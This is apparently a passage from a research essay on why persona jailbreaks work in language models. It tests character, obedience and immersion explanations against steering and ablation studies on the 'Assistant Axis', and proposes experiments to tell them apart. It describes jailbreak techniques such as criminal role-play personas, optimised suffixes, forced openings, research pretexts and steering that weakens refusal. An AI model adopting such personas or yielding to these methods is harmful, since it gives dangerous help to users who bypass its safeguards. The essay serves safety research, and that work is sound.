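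The developers of closed models could make that measurement themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 frontier model, includes analyses of the model's internals, according to a third-party summary titled *Section 4b*. But no developer appears to have published projections onto the Assistant Axis for one of its frontier models, in ordinary use or during a jailbreak.

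## What movement away from the Assistant says about why jailbreaks work

Pushing a model back towards the Assistant makes persona jailbreaks less harmful, at least in the open models tested. It is less clear whether the push removes a harmful character, makes the model less likely to follow a role-play instruction, or only makes it play its role less fully.

### Three readings of the same movement

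On the character reading, the prompt makes the model take on a character it learned about in pretraining, and the harmful answer comes from that character's habits. The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found fits this reading well, because it is active both on disreputable characters in pretraining text and on persona jailbreaks. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also fits. It fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants took on traits from the characters they resembled, although the stories were not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. If this reading is right, a jailbroken model should be in much the same internal state as a model writing that character's lines in a novel, and its answers should become harmless once it leaves that state.

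On the obedience reading, the model is still the Assistant during a persona jailbreak. It follows an instruction to play a criminal much as it would follow an instruction to write in French, and its movement along the axis reflects that role-play. Research on a training technique called inoculation prompting gives this reading some support. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave in general, but Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which the user's messages explicitly asked for insecure code and the general misbehaviour did not appear. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. A persona jailbreak also asks for the bad behaviour openly, so by the same logic it need not change how the model represents the Assistant's character.

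Making a model more compliant can also weaken its refusals without any role-play. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B towards compliance, and both became more willing to answer jailbreaks. The proposed explanation is that steering makes the first few words of an answer more agreeable, and the rest follows from them. If jailbreaks work through obedience, their success should depend mainly on how they word their instructions and much less on the personality of the character the model is asked to play.

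On the immersion reading, the axis mostly measures how absorbed the model is in a part, or how theatrical its writing is, and the harm comes from what the role involves. The best evidence for this is an experiment on Gemma 3 4B in *Many Are My Names*, which found eleven features that made text more literary when strengthened and more like the Assistant when suppressed. Strengthening any of them moved activations from the Assistant towards the role-played personas, along an axis built like Lu and colleagues', and suppressing it moved them in the opposite direction. These shifts remained after the researchers subtracted the movement expected from simple overlap between the feature and the axis.

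Other descriptions of the axis also suggest that it partly reflects style. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, the words most strongly associated with the role-play end of Qwen's axes were mainly Chinese literary terms. When Lu and colleagues compared Qwen's axis with their trait vectors, the traits at the opposite end from the Assistant included "enigmatic" and "dramatic", but also "subversive", which is more than a matter of style.

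If the immersion reading is right, a criminal persona that talks like a management consultant should lie close to the Assistant on the axis and still give harmful help. The reading is mainly about what the axis measures, so either of the other explanations of the harm could also be true.

### Testing the readings against the evidence

The character reading requires differences between characters to exist before post-training, and Lu and colleagues found them in Gemma's base model. But the other readings predict this too. An obedient actor needs a stock of characters to play, which would most obviously come from pretraining. A base model also has to distinguish plain exposition from theatrical prose to predict either. The finding therefore doesn't favour the character reading over the others, though a base model without these differences would have been a serious problem for it.

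Some behaviour of post-trained models is harder for the character reading to explain. If refusal is only a habit of the Assistant, it should disappear from text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that appeared to be instructions for making a biological weapon, with no chat formatting. The model always changed the subject. In another test, it continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a very harmful one. In one example, the model chose the outcome leading to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

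Some of what post-training teaches therefore seems to affect whatever the model writes, and changing the character alone might not remove it. Marks and colleagues report this resistance for certain kinds of extremely harmful content. It may be weaker for the milder requests that make up much of the persona jailbreak test set.

Roles equally far from the Assistant, such as the angel and the demon, can differ in how harmful they are, which rules out the idea that distance from the Assistant is all that matters. The difference fits the immersion reading, which claims that the content of the role produces the harm. It also fits the character reading, because angels and demons behave differently in pretraining text, and the obedience reading, because an instruction to be an angel is not an instruction to do harm.

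Other directions may better indicate whether a character is dangerous. In Qwen, the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler are near one end of Lu and colleagues' third principal component, and the caregiver, counselor and healer are near the other. They tentatively interpret this component as running from empathetic to blunt. They don't report whether it predicts harmful answers, which would be easy to check with the role-play conversations they collected.

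The role-played personas in *Many Are My Names* kept many of the Assistant's features. This could mean that the Assistant is only acting, but it doesn't show which character's values decide whether the model helps. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that one persona plays another, and they distinguish faithful actors, which set their own goals aside while in character, from unfaithful ones. If the Assistant played a smuggler faithfully, its features could stay active while the smuggler's habits determined the answer.

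Zhong and Li found that their compliant-persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, which is some evidence against the claim that the axis measures obedience. However, their direction reflects willingness to give full answers, and willingness to adopt a role on request could lie along a different direction.

Wang and colleagues provide a clearer example of a model that is very compliant without taking on a malicious character. They tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query, with no safety training. It scored only 7% on their misalignment test, because of bad behaviour in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became broadly malicious, as the ordinary version did. Obedience could therefore be enough to explain a harmful answer, but this result doesn't show that persona jailbreaks rely on it.

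### What a successful intervention leaves open

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, steering models towards the Assistant mostly made their answers harmless. This counts against a strict version of the immersion reading, in which the axis tracks only style. If that version were right, a model playing a theatrical criminal should have spoken more plainly but still given harmful answers. The results are compatible with a weaker version, in which a model that is less absorbed in its role applies more of its usual judgement.

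In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen with its activations capped kept playing the information broker but did not give the harmful help. This is a problem for the obedience reading, because it means the cap did not work simply by stopping the model from obeying.

An effective intervention still doesn't prove that the jailbreak works through the same direction. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever

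$$c - a > 0,$$

where $a$ is its projection onto the Assistant Axis and $c$ is the combined effect of everything else in the prompt that favours a harmful answer. Without a jailbreak, let $a = 6$ and $c = 2$, which gives −4 and a safe answer. The jailbreak lowers $a$ to 5 and raises $c$ to 9, which gives 4 and a harmful answer. Steering that adds 5 to $a$ brings the total to −1, so the answer is safe again. But movement along the axis contributed only 1 of the 8 points by which the jailbreak changed the total. Restoring $a$ to exactly 6 would leave the total at 3, and the answer would still be harmful.

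Capping comes closer to exact restoration than constant steering does, but it still overcorrects slightly because it raises low projections without lowering high ones. This overcorrection could account for part of the nearly 60% reduction in harmful answers.

Studies of steering in other directions show that a direction's name can be misleading. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, steering towards self-awareness alone led to harmful answers 42% of the time, and adding a simple attack raised this to 80%. Harm was related to how much each steering vector overlapped with the refusal direction, and removing the overlap reduced it, so the example does not show that jailbreaks normally work by making a model self-aware. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that removing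 the overlap does not fully restore safety, so the overlap is only part of the explanation. Some of the Assistant Axis's effect might similarly come from another, unidentified direction.

Removing a direction can be just as hard to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson removed a persona direction from OLMo-3, which changed the model's decision on one of 100 held-out requests. Removing random directions changed none, and removing a direction associated with the model's judgements changed 12. In a separate test, OLMo's compliance with borderline requests depended on which persona the prompt described. Removing the refusal direction brought these differences close to zero, but it also raised overall compliance from 75% to 100%. When a model complies with every request, no difference between personas can remain, whatever caused it, so this result doesn't establish that the personas affected compliance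 through refusal.

### Jailbreaks that assign no persona

All three readings are about prompts that give the model a character to play, which many jailbreaks do not do. No one appears to have published projections onto the Assistant Axis for optimised strings, forced openings or prompts full of compliant examples. The closest work on research pretexts is Chowdhury and colleagues' study, which combined them with professional personas but did not measure projections onto the axis.

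These projections would help show whether low values are specific to role-play. Marks and colleagues think that a model given an optimised string still simulates the Assistant, but badly. A large fall in the projection before the answer begins would be hard to reconcile with this, and would suggest that low projections accompany failures of refusal in general. When the answer's opening words are forced, they argue that the model infers from those agreeable words that the Assistant is complying, so any change in the projection should come after them. Prompts full of compliant examples might even raise the projection, because the examples are often practical instructions, which tend to keep a model close to the Assistant.

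The nearest published measurement is in *From Stories to Features* (2026), which tested how optimised strings change a model's similarity to a large set of concept vectors. The researchers generated a string for each of 620 harmful requests in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the strings made harmful answers more common in every model. For each concept $k$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated

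$$\Delta c_{k,\ell} = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}_{\ell}, \mathbf{v}_{k,\ell}) - \cos(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{suffix}}_{\ell}, \mathbf{v}_{k,\ell}),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation at the last token of the prompt, without the string ("base") or with it ("suffix"), and $\mathbf{v}$ is the concept's vector. A positive value means that the string made the activations less similar to the concept. The averages combine successful and failed attacks, though, and the Assistant Axis was not one of the directions. Adding it would require little extra work once someone had computed it for these models.

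An older study suggests that changing what a model infers about the user, rather than the model's own character, can also lead to harmful answers. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 13B on 100 requests, most of them harmful, which another model had reworded to make the harm less obvious. Without intervention, the model answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of the time. The researchers then built steering vectors from yes/no questions about the user's traits. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised the rate to 52%, while subtracting a vector for refusal raised it only to about 42%.

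Telling the model about the user worked much less well. Of the positive descriptions, only "curious" raised the rate significantly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model distrusts users who describe themselves positively.

They also decoded the model's activations into text to see how it interpreted the requests. Subtracting the selfish-user vector made its interpretations more charitable. For example, it explained a request for misinformation about a current event as material for a fictional study meant to encourage critical thinking. A research pretext could work similarly, by making the user seem legitimate while the model remains the Assistant.

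But the vector may not have isolated the model's picture of the user. Its cosine similarity with the refusal vector was 0.88, so subtracting it also removed a good deal of refusal. Part of this similarity probably arose because the researchers built both vectors from questions answered "yes". Even their vectors for refusing and fulfilling a request, which have opposite meanings, were very similar in the early layers. The study also predates the Assistant Axis, so nobody knows whether the steered model stayed close to its default character.

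### A comparison that could separate the readings

Lu and colleagues could start by using data they already have to check whether openings with lower projections led to more harmful answers within a single role. Their correlation between projection and harm combines differences between the 275 roles with differences between the ten openings for each role. Within one role, the character and its instructions stay the same while the projection varies between openings. If the relationship held within roles such as the smuggler, distance from the Assistant would matter beyond the choice of role. If it disappeared, the published correlation would mostly reflect which roles lie far from the Assistant. The openings contain different questions, though, which might affect the later answers in some other way.

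A new experiment could then pair harmful roles with harmless ones that have the same projection, measured on a neutral question and again just before the answer to a harmful one. If one role in a pair still gave more harmful answers, its position on the axis could not be the reason. This comparison alone wouldn't distinguish between the readings, because under all of them a harmful role such as a smuggler could behave worse than a harmless one such as a ghost at the same distance from the Assistant. The experiment would also need to vary each role's voice, the wording of its instructions and the model's stage of training. The table shows what each reading predicts.

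| Test | Character | Obedience | Immersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same criminal a plain, professional voice | Projection stays low | Projection stays low while the model follows the role-play instruction | Projection rises, but harmful help continues |
| Compare roles in a base model and its post-trained version | The roles that write the most harmful text in the base model make the best jailbreaks | Success depends more on how the prompt words its instructions | Roles move similarly in both models, but the movement doesn't predict success |
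| Return the projection to its value without the role | Harmful help falls | Little changes, because the projection is only a record of obedience | The voice becomes plainer, but harmful help continues |

The base model has to write its own text, whereas in Lu and colleagues' comparison it only read the post-trained model's answers. The researchers could present each character as part of a document and let the model continue it. They should use the same documents with the post-trained model, or a difference in format could look like a difference in training. Base models also rarely refuse, so researchers would learn little from their overall rate of harmful text. They should instead check whether the roles come out in the same order in both models.

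The third test needs control edits along random directions, each changing the activations by the same amount as the edit along the axis. At least some of these directions should be ones along which the model's activations normally vary, because purely random directions are a weak control. The researchers should also apply every edit to harmless role-play. If an edit stops a smuggler character from giving criminal advice but also stops a ghost character from telling its story, it has disrupted role-play in general, and its success would not show that the smuggler's character was the source of the harm.
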